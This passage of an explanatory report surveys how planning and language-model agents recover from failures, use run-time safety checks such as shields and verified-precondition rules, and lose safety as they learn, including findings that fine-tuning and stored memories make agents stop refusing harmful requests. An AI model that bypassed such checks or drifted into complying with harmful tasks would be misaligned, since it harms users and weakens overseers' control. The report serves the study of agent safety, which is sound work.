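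For the disk agent, this leaves two important checks. Just before deleting the papers, it should lock the folder and compare it with the copy on tape. This detects an incomplete copy or a revision a colleague made after the archive step. Before reporting success, the agent should read the disk's actual usage, because the deletion may have freed less space than the plan predicted.

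## Recovering after a failure: stopping, undoing and replanning

Suppose the disk agent compares the tape with the folder and finds that the tape holds only half the papers. The folder is still on disk, so nothing is lost yet. The agent can continue in several ways, each safe only under certain conditions.

| Response | For the disk agent | Safe only if |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the action | Run the archive command again | A second attempt does no harm, whatever the first one did |
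| Repair the plan | Add a step that loads a second tape, and keep the rest | The remaining steps still have everything they need |
| Replan from the current state | Look for other files to remove | The agent knows the current state and can still reach the goal from it |
| Undo earlier steps | Erase the partial copy and unload the tape | The agent can reverse each step, and nobody relies on the results |
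| Stop and ask | Leave the disk alone and report the problem | Nothing gets worse while the agent waits |

Retrying usually takes the least effort, but it can do harm. If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the bank received it, and a second request may pay the bill twice. The agent should check the account before retrying. Retrying is also useless if the cause is permanent, such as a tape that is too small.

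### Repairing the plan or making a new one

*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repairing a plan with replanning from scratch. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could also be faster. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites figures from one of the 2006 experiments, in which repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. It also cites a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, in which repair kept 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning 57–65%. Replanning had the higher success rate only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model did the planning. Repair isn't always faster, because in the worst case adapting an old plan takes as much work as making a new one.

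Staying close to the old plan matters when others depend on it. A person may have approved it, or another agent may be waiting for one of its steps. But a similar plan can still break the agent's commitments, and *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) treats similarity and keeping commitments as separate aims. If the disk agent has promised a colleague a free tape drive by noon, changing a single step could break the promise, while a completely new plan could keep it.

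Tewari treats the choice as a comparison of costs. Let c_R and c_P be the costs of repairing and replanning, and let Δ be the value lost because the repaired plan is worse than the best new one. Let D_R and D_P be the number of actions that each method changes, and σ the cost to other people of each change. The agent should repair if

c_R + Δ + σD_R < c_P + σD_P.

The terms on the left grow with the share of the plan that the failure affects, so the agent should repair the plan after slight damage and replan after extensive damage. With Tewari's illustrative values for a 30-step plan, repair is better for damage of up to about 32% of the plan if changes inconvenience nobody. That limit rises to about 65% if the inconvenience to other people from each change is a twelfth of the effort of making a new plan. As language models reduce that effort, inconvenience to others becomes the main reason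 to keep an old plan.

How far the damage spreads depends on the structure of the plan, because the agent must recheck every step that relies on the failed one. In a chain of twelve steps, each dependent on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 6.5 steps on average, including the failed step. If the same steps form three independent chains of four, the average is 2.5. Tewari's results are mathematical and don't come from tests on agents, and someone still has to choose a value for σ.

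### Dead ends and safe states

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. For example, if the goal includes keeping a set of papers and the only copy is gone, no plan can succeed. An agent that replans only after something has gone wrong may already be in a dead end.

*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) studies how to avoid dead ends when events outside the agent's control can change the world. In one test problem, an underwater vehicle has to take samples at several places on a grid and return to its starting point. Passing ships destroy the vehicle if they move onto its square. In the other, an agent collects objects from platforms, some of which shrink and eventually disappear.

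A state is *safe* if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing. A *robust plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches its goal whichever events occur. A square that a ship could enter is unsafe, but the vehicle may have to cross it. The method allows this only as part of a sequence of actions that is certain to end in a safe state.

To find such sequences, the planner tracks every fact that events could have changed by each step. It accepts an action only if no event so far could have removed one of its preconditions. In one example, the vehicle can cross safely because it needs only five steps, while a ship needs eight to reach the vehicle's path. The test is cautious and sometimes rejects a plan that would have worked.

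The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a robust plan all the way to the goal and carries it out if there is one.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row. If it finds none, it allows two in a row, then three, up to a set limit.
3. It carries out the longest opening part of this plan that is certain to work and to end in a safe state.
4. If no opening part qualifies, it looks for a robust detour to the plan's next safe state. If there is no detour either, it waits.
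5. It observes the world and returns to step 3 until it reaches the goal.

Chrpa and colleagues ran this method and three others 100 times on each of twelve problems, six of each type. The table gives the average share of successful runs.

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| Replan after every event | 68.8% | 7.8% |
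| Head for a safe state when danger is near | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Plan between safe states | 100% | 100% |

Replanning after every event didn't help, because the new plans still didn't account for the possible effects of later events. Planning between safe states took an average of 0.4 to 7 seconds per run, depending on the problem. A planner that looked for a plan covering every possible outcome solved only one of the twelve problems within half an hour.

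The method needs a person to specify which states are safe, and it assumes that the agent can observe everything and that its actions always work. Robust plans tend to exist only when safe states are close together. For example, no fixed sequence of actions is certain to get an agent across three shrinking platforms in a row. A more flexible agent could wait on the first platform until the other two were large enough, and step back if the first became too small. Chrpa and colleagues' agent might stay on solid ground forever, safe but never achieving its goal.

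### A rule for irreversible actions

A robot at a real outpost can't observe everything, and its actions sometimes fail. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for these conditions and tests it on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. The base's inventory may be wrong, and a reply from Earth takes about five minutes. A language model proposes the plans, and a separate program approves or blocks each action.

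The program keeps a list of statements about the base and marks each one true, false or undecided. Apart from a few trusted facts supplied at the start, such as the surveyed positions of equipment, it marks a statement true or false only on the basis of physical measurements or replies from Earth, not the inventory or the language model's own claims. The program allows a reversible action unless a precondition is marked false, but it allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is marked true.

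The rover loses only a little time if it reaches for a spare part that isn't where the inventory lists it. But removing a module from a live power unit permanently damages the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth first. The program treats this permission as another precondition, one it can settle only by asking. When the model proposes an irreversible action too early, the program finds the set of measurements and requests that would settle the action's preconditions before any deadline using the fewest resources.

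Under this rule, the disk agent could load a tape it assumed was blank, but it would have to read the copy back before deleting the papers.

Huang and colleagues proved three theorems:

- **Safety.** No irreversible action starts with a false precondition, however bad the plans or the inventory. This assumes that conclusive measurements are correct, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing else changes between the last reading and the action.
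- **Cost.** Any method that insists on verified preconditions must spend a certain minimum time establishing them. The program achieves this minimum unless some other action could have settled the same facts more cheaply.
- **Completion.** Every run eventually ends either with the goal verified or in a *certified hold*. This also assumes that the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists, that one exists until the run ends, and that each action has some minimum chance of working.

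A certified hold is a stop accompanied by a proof that no method relying on verified knowledge could carry out a particular irreversible action during the rest of the mission, for instance because Earth has refused permission. An ordinary safe stop shows only that the robot has run out of prepared procedures.

The researchers first tested the program in a simplified simulation, where a search program made the plans. The program being tested allowed no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with correct measurements, even when every inventory entry was false or the researchers had corrupted every plan containing an irreversible action. A rule that allowed any action not known to be impossible led to hazardous actions in about 7% of trials.

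A separate test of the completion theorem used 1,000 trials, in which each action fully succeeded 84.7% of the time. All 1,000 ended with the goal verified, after at most 25 rounds of planning. When the researchers halved the success rate of actions, 991 trials reached the goal and nine hit the 80-action limit first. These results don't show that a language model would do as well, because the planning was done by a search program that always finds a valid plan if one exists.

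The researchers then used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner in a detailed simulation of the rover. Of 58 runs, 48 reached the goal and four ended in a certified hold. In three of those four, the researchers had arranged for Earth to refuse permission, and the rover stopped with the module still in place. In the fourth, the model proposed asking Earth too late to get a reply before Earth set below the horizon, and the program stopped the run at once.

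During the 58 runs, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions before their preconditions were settled, and the researchers inserted four more. The program held back all 23. In 36 runs under the more permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such actions, eight of which were hazardous.

The remaining six runs ended without verified success. In one, the rover finished its task but couldn't confirm it. In the other five, an item ended up on the ground or somewhere else the rover couldn't retrieve it from. The program classed picking up and placing items as mostly reversible, based on what these actions do when they work, but a failed attempt could lead to a dead end.

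The safety guarantee also depends on the sensors. The rover's readings were wrong about 0.7% of the time. In the simplified trials, error rates of up to 2% led to no hazardous actions, but at a rate of 5%, two of 1,000 trials each had one. The simulation stopped the mission clock while the model was computing, which took a median of about 12 minutes per run. On the Moon, the deadline for asking Earth could pass in that time. The rule would still prevent unsafe actions, but more missions might end in a hold.

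### A drone whose safety checks can end the mission

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) also separates planning from safety checks. A language model writes a drone's complete flight plan in a single call, and a safety layer checks each movement. If the plan specifies a forbidden altitude, the layer substitutes a permitted one. If a movement would take the drone outside its permitted area, the layer aborts the movement and reports the failure to the model, which may replan a limited number of times.

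In preliminary simulations with 108 instructions, Uysal and colleagues found that these aborts could cause the whole mission to fail, but they don't report how often. Eight of the instructions tested safety violations, and failing may be the right outcome for those. For a legitimate mission, the drone needs a different route, which the safety layer can't supply. The rover's program can often do more, because an action may be blocked by a missing fact that the program can measure. Substituting an altitude is also risky, since later steps may depend on the original one.

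### How well language-model agents recover

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks that require several tools. They ran each task normally and with four kinds of tool failure. They counted an agent as recovering if it retried after a temporary failure, found another route, or gave up when no route existed. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

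| What the failed tool returned | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data in the correct format | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The most common errors were trusting corrupted data and repeatedly retrying without success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when the tools worked, but only 21.9% when one failed and the prompt included no warning. With the warning, it completed 42.0%. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task completion but only 4.9 points in recovery. Stronger models have been released since these tests.

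When agents repeat a tool call after a fault, they usually change the arguments. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of runs after a fault, but with identical arguments in fewer than 2%. A monitor that looks only for identical calls would miss most of these repeats. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. With a tool missing, 39.9% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, compared with 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs.

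Advice on how to recover has had mixed results. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder, using agents that worked in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. Across three comparisons, the advice changed success rates by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. A revised version helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger models already completed the cases where recovery was possible. Zhu and colleagues' warning may have helped more because they compared it with a prompt that didn't mention failures.

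The right response also depends on the failure. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore separates cases where a retry can work from those that require another tool and those with no solution. Otherwise, an agent can score badly for a sensible retry just because the failure persisted.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping to ask for instructions is a good default for a rover beside a power unit, but an underwater vehicle in the path of a ship has to reach a safe square before it stops.

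Software can have unsafe stopping points too. Suppose an agent is changing a database password that ten programs use. It changes the password on the server, updates three programs and then runs into an error. If it stops to ask for help, the other seven programs can't connect until somebody answers. Tests of recovery can easily miss this problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, for example, the injected faults never leave the environment half-changed.

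The agent can avoid the problem by ordering the steps differently. It first sets the server to accept both passwords, then updates the programs one at a time, and removes the old password only after confirming that all ten can connect with the new one. Until that last step, the agent can stop at any point without cutting off a program.

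## Learning that changes a plan or an action model

An agent that keeps meeting the same failure can learn from it instead of recovering each time. But learning can harm a planner. It can change a plan so that a property someone had checked no longer holds, as when the disk agent drops its archive step. It can produce a wrong action model, so that the planner mispredicts the effects of its actions. It can also slow the planner down, even if all its plans remain correct.

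### Checking the plan again after each change

Gordon designed a cycle to catch changes that break a property:

1. A person writes the agents' plans, or an evolutionary algorithm develops them in a simulator by making random changes and keeping those that work well.
2. A model checker verifies the plans before deployment, and the designers repair any that fail.
3. The agents start work. If conditions change, one agent makes one small change to its plan.
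4. An agent with enough computing power, such as the lander, rebuilds the combined plan if necessary and checks it again.
5. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or uses the counterexample to repair the plan.

Gordon left methods of repair to later work and concentrated on making the fourth step fast. She looked for changes that can never break a property, because these need no check. In her plans, each transition between states has a condition listing the actions that trigger it. The table summarises what she proved.

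| Change | Invariance, in a single plan | Response, in a single plan | Either property, when agents have separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or an action, or narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move an action from one transition to another existing one out of the same state, or make the agent stay in its current state | Preserved | May break | May break |
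| Add a transition or an action, or widen a condition | May break | May break | May break |

Deleting a transition from a plan is safe because it can only remove action sequences, so if every sequence satisfied a property before, the remaining ones still do. This holds even if the transition was on the way from a trigger to its response, because the sequences that used it disappear as well. However, the proof covers only infinite sequences, so the learner must separately make sure that a deletion doesn't leave the agent with no allowed action.

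Skipping a step adds a transition, so it isn't a deletion in this sense. If the disk agent only removes its archive action, it can never reach the state in which it deletes the papers. To delete them without archiving them first, it needs a new transition that bypasses the archive step, and a new transition may break any property.

Moving an action within a single plan can't break an invariance property, because it never makes a new action possible. But it can break a response property by creating a loop. Suppose the disk agent uncompresses a file, searches it and compresses it again. If learning makes the agent return to the search whenever it would have compressed the file, it may search forever.

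### Two changes to the lander's plan

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes its transmit action. In Gordon's full plan, the lander can also pause in its Transmitting state, so it still has an action available. It can no longer transmit while the intermediary rover delivers, so the invariance property holds. As long as the intermediary is receiving, the lander pauses twice, takes its receive action and starts again. The response property therefore holds too, and nobody needs to run the model checker.

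The new plan is useless, though. The intermediary starts delivering only after a transmission, so under the new plan it never starts, and no more samples reach the lander. The response property requires only that the lander take its receive action, not that anything arrive. Proving that a change preserves the properties doesn't show that the agents can still do their job.

Now suppose the transmitter works, but the lander has a large backlog of data. It changes its plan so that it stays in its Transmitting state after a transmission instead of switching to receiving. The lander's own plan contains no new action, but the combined plan now allows this run:

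1. The far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits. The intermediary moves to its Delivering state as before, but the lander stays in Transmitting.
2. The intermediary delivers while the lander transmits, which the invariance property forbids.

The lander can keep transmitting forever. If it does, it never receives, so the response property also fails. The intermediary's plan relied on the lander's old timing, so checking the lander's plan alone would miss both violations.

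### Checking only what changed

When a change might break a property, the agent can still avoid rechecking the whole plan by using incremental reverification. Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, explained the idea in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*. Suppose an agent must always keep a minimum distance from another, and learning changes one instruction from "move from location 3 to location 4" to "move from location 3 to location 6". The checker needs to examine only that instruction and the parts of the plan that depend on it.

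Gordon's general method updates the joint states affected by the change and restarts the search from those that the original check reached. If the change only widens the condition on a transition, a few simple tests are enough. For an invariance property, the checker tests whether any newly allowed action is forbidden. For a response property, it rejects the change if a new action is a trigger. It also rejects the change if every action already on the transition was a response and a new one isn't, because an earlier trigger might have relied on a response at that point.

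Gordon compared these methods with full checks on random plans for three agents. Each agent's plan had up to 45 states, giving up to 91,125 joint states. The largest speedup was for response properties after widening a condition in a joint plan. A full check took an average of 2,871 seconds, while the simple tests took about six millionths of a second, which is nearly half a billion times faster.

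That figure overstates how much time an agent would usually save. The full check listed every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and searching for each one separately took much of the time, whereas the simple tests only accept or reject the change. In another experiment with plans of the same size, where the changes happened to break nothing, rebuilding the combined plan and checking it in full took 0.77 seconds. The general incremental method took 0.09 seconds, about eight times faster. After a change that widened a condition, the general method took 2,424 seconds, only slightly less than the full check.

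The simple tests for response properties also reject many harmless changes. Half of their results on the largest plans were false alarms, though they never accept a change that breaks the property. Gordon argued that this matters little, because the agent can try many other changes in less time than one full check takes. This works only if one of those changes is both acceptable and useful.

In the interview, Gordon said she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems because of the computation they need. Over her career she had come to prefer run-time checking, though she still wanted strict guarantees for systems such as an aircraft's wing controls. She also called self-repair critical to building adaptive systems that people can trust. Other researchers continued with incremental reverification, including Musliner, who had earlier helped develop CIRCA.

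### Learning what an action requires

Reverification doesn't help if the action model is wrong. Many methods learn an action model by trial and error. The agent guesses what an action requires, tries it, and corrects the model if the action fails. This is too risky if one failure could do serious damage.

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to learn an action model using only recordings of successful runs, such as those of a person operating the agent by hand. The method treats every fact that was true before an action as a precondition until a recording shows that the action also works without that fact.

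A recording gives the state *s* before each action and the state *s′* after it. For an action *a*, the method sets

pre(a) = the intersection of all recorded *s*,

eff(a) = the union of all recorded *s′* \ *s*.

Here *s′* \ *s* contains the facts the action changed. A fact can be negative, such as "the papers are not on disk".

Suppose the disk agent has recordings of three deletions of the papers. The table shows the state before each one.

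| Deletion | Papers on disk | Papers on tape | Tape in drive | Disk use below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After each deletion, the papers are no longer on disk, disk use is below 90%, and nothing else has changed, so those two facts become the learned effects. From the first recording alone, the method would infer that deletion requires all four facts in that row. The second recording shows that the tape needn't be in the drive, and the third shows that the disk needn't be too full. The remaining preconditions are that the papers are on disk and on tape.

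The real command requires only that the papers be on disk. The method also keeps the precondition that they be on tape, because no recording shows a deletion without a tape copy. This also keeps the predictions right, because the planner can never use the action where its effects haven't been observed.

Stern and Juba proved that every plan found with the learned model will reach its goal in the real world. But the planner may find no plan when one exists. If the tape drive breaks, the disk agent can't plan to delete any folder it has always archived first, even one full of junk. With no recordings, it can't plan anything.

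More recordings reduce this price. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of facts that describe a state, and *d* the largest number of values that any of these facts can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will solve at least a share 1 − ε of solvable problems if the number of recordings *m* satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

With ten actions, twenty yes-or-no facts, and ε and δ both at 5%, about 7,900 recordings are enough in the worst case, and often fewer will do. This figure depends on new problems coming from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the mix changes, the agent may fail more often to find a plan, but any plan it finds will still work.

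All this depends on complete and correct recordings and on actions that always have the same effects. The learner would draw wrong conclusions from a log that lists a half-written tape as a good copy. "Safe" here means only that the plan will run and reach its goal. If somebody once deletes the papers without a copy, the recording counts as a success, and the method drops the tape from the preconditions. The archive step was in the model only because people had always taken it. To keep that precaution, a designer needs a separate constraint that learning can't remove.

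*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) combines this cautious approach with an optimistic one, which also learns from failed attempts. The cautious model yields plans that will work. The optimistic model allows every plan the evidence hasn't ruled out, so if it contains no plan for a task, the agent can decline the task instead of waiting for more recordings.

More recent methods can learn from incomplete recordings. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) learns from sequences of images without action labels. A neural network predicts the states, the actions and the action model together, and an optimisation step corrects some of the predictions so that they follow the logic of planning. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) estimates the probability of each effect when the learner can see only part of each state.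 Such methods can use far more of the data that real agents produce. But their predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and estimated probabilities can't guarantee that every plan will work.

### Rules that cost more than they save

Learning can also make a planner worse even when everything it learns is true. PRODIGY, a planner that used STRIPS-like actions, learned control rules from problems it had worked on. A control rule tells the planner which choice to select, reject or prefer during its search. For example, the disk agent might learn to reject any plan that archives a folder larger than the tape. A good rule saves the planner from exploring a dead end, but testing whether the rule applies takes time. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) pointed out in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the rules must save more time in total than the tests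 take. Researchers call the failure to meet this condition the utility problem.

Let *p* be the share of decisions to which a rule applies, *s* the average search time it saves when it applies, and *c* the average time needed to test it. The rule is worth keeping if

p × s > c.

Suppose a rule applies to one decision in 50 and saves 40 milliseconds each time, but testing whether it applies adds 1 millisecond to every decision. The rule saves an average of only 0.8 milliseconds per decision, which is less than the test takes. A hundred such rules would slow decisions by an average of 20 milliseconds, even though each rule helps when it applies.

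PRODIGY therefore estimated how much time each rule saved and how much it took to use while it solved problems, and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's 1988 book of the same name, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains, nearly matching rules that people had written. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, rather than from successes. Zito-Wolf also notes that the estimates can credit poor rules with some of the savings from good ones, so PRODIGY may misjudge which to keep.

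In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry tested a problem solver that keeps every rule it learns. After each training problem, they counted the comparisons it needed to solve a set of test problems. In a simple language-parsing domain, the count was lowest after four training problems and then rose steadily. In an artificial domain of family relationships, it was lowest after three.

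Their tests with blocks suggest why. When every problem involved a tower of two blocks, the program learned all the rules it needed from the first problem, and its performance then stayed constant. When some problems involved taller towers, the rules it learned for those made it perform worse on easier problems. Holder and Chaudhry suggest that the program should learn every rule until its performance on a separate set of problems starts to fall.

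The plans are still correct but take longer to find, so neither a model checker nor a test of the finished plans will detect this kind of harm. An agent that met its deadlines when it was new may start to miss them. Engineers can detect the slowdown by timing the planner on the same problems after each round of learning.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent may have no explicit plan to verify. It adjusts its behaviour after each reward, and the result may be a neural network that nobody can check in full. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a separate program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. Designers build the shield before learning starts,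 so its guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent learns.

In one example, an agent controls the valve of a hot-water tank and tries to use as little energy as possible. Nobody has told it how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Designers build the shield from two descriptions:

- **The specification** states what must never happen. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
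- **The abstract model** states what the environment can do. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second.

A program combines the two into a game between the shield and the environment. At each step, the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the shield then picks a valve setting. The program finds the states from which the shield can keep the tank safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the program built a shield in less than a second.

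The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add six litres, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. Similarly, the level can fall by three litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield allows the agent to close the valve only at four litres or more. A safeguard that checked only whether the current level was within limits would act too late in both cases.

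Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents broke no safety rule and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. In most cases they also learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

A shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training. In one version, the agent receives the reward for the replacement as if its own choice had earned it, so it never has to learn which actions are unsafe. In another, the agent receives a penalty for each unsafe choice, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them.

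A shield can keep a valve open for three seconds, but like other run-time checks, it can't enforce a response property that has no deadline.

### When the shield's model is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstract model allows. If someone fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. Up to nine more litres can then flow in over the next three seconds, enough to make the tank overflow.

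Once the water rises faster than the model allows, the shield stops protecting the tank and permits every action. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so the program that builds it counts any departure from the model as a game already won, in which every action is acceptable. Designers could instead use such a departure as an alarm and hand control to a simple fallback, such as closing the valve.

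The abstract model can be imprecise, as long as it covers everything the environment can do. If the designers had allowed for an inflow of up to 3 litres a second, the shield would have forbidden opening the valve above 90 litres. That would have restricted the agent more than the old pump required, but the tank would have been safe with either pump. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are safe in a state without knowing something about where they may lead.

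Later research has made shields more flexible. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with specifications with variable parameters, such as a maximum water level. This helps when the rule changes, but the shield still needs a correct model of the environment.

Learning that model from logs is risky because water could flow in faster than the logs have ever recorded. Baheri and Wei's filter uses the worst case for calls that are rare in its logs, but it can't guard against a result that nobody has listed.

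## Language-model agents that learn from experience

Gordon could reverify her agents because their plans were small automata. A language-model agent has no such plan to check. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the text in its prompt and the tools it can run. Learning can change any of these, and a safety test covers only the combination the testers tried.

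| Route | What changes | Why an earlier test may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights | Every response depends on the weights, so training on one kind of task can change behaviour on another |
| Stored memories | Notes on earlier tasks, which the agent adds to its prompt | The model is the same, but it now reads text that the testers never gave it |
| Self-written tools and workflows | The programs the agent runs and the order in which it calls models | New code may contain faults, or may suit only the task for which the agent wrote it |
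| Examples in context | Other agents' work, or earlier attempts, in the current prompt | The model may imitate them even if its instructions forbid it |

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harm even without an attacker. They tested agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows, and found that the agents became less safe in all four cases.

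### Training on harmless tasks

One study examined training methods including Absolute-Zero, in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model it tested that had trained on self-generated data did worse on safety tests afterwards, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Tests at intervals during 200 training steps showed a gradual decline in safety performance. A computer-using agent trained by another method stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

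*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In this study, the examples showed agents completing ordinary web or coding tasks. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
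|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Qwen refused slightly more harmful tasks after fine-tuning but completed four times as many. Part of the increase in harm therefore probably comes from greater skill, since a model that can't navigate a website can do little harm there. Llama and Gemini, however, became much less likely to refuse. Llama's refusals on the web test had all begun with "I cannot", and after fine-tuning it gave much higher probability to words that begin the task.

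How much fine-tuning weakens refusal depends on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions of seven chat models. Data for specific tasks mostly changed refusal by only a few percentage points, but the mathematics problems in GSM8K raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. Agent demonstrations may affect refusal more as general instructions do, because each one shows a model doing what somebody asked.

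Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning also shifted harmful compliance by up to 26 points. A safety test of one trained copy therefore doesn't show whether another copy is safe, even if the developer used the same model and data for both.

### Memories of successful tasks

An agent's memory can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software repairs over three rounds and summarise the strategies it used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

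Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with memories drawn only from harmless web or household tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one of them, BrowserART, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When agents kept adding memories as they worked, GPT-4o reached 51%. Replacing the memories with equally long extra instructions brought it back to 38%, so the longer prompt alone was not the main cause.

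Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the memories' content, which mostly covers how to carry out a task and not when to decline one. In a minority of cases, a memory only helped the agent format its output, so that it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Memories that are wrong or out of date

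Agents tend to copy what they did last time, including the mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of deciding what to store. An agent that answers questions about medical records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Storing every attempt reduced this to 13.0%, while storing only correct attempts raised it to 38.9%.

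The researchers identified correct attempts by comparing them with known answers, which a working agent doesn't have. When a language model filtered the attempts instead, the agent scored 31.4% on medical records. With this kind of filter, though, a driving agent scored 37.0%, worse than the 40.5% it scored with a fixed memory.

A model's written lessons can become faulty if it keeps rewriting them, even when they are based on correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle. Repeated rewriting had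 dropped details, merged different kinds of puzzle and turned narrow lessons into general rules.

Stronger models' scores also rose and then fell when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained overall, rising from 40% to 58% before falling to 48%. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is a reason to.

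A memory can also be accurate when the agent stores it and become false later. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it. A user says he cycles to work every day, for example, and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark then asks three kinds of question:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
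- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of those worded as if the old fact were still true. When it had to infer the change from a different fact, as with the broken leg, its accuracy fell to 69% on the direct questions and 14% on the others.

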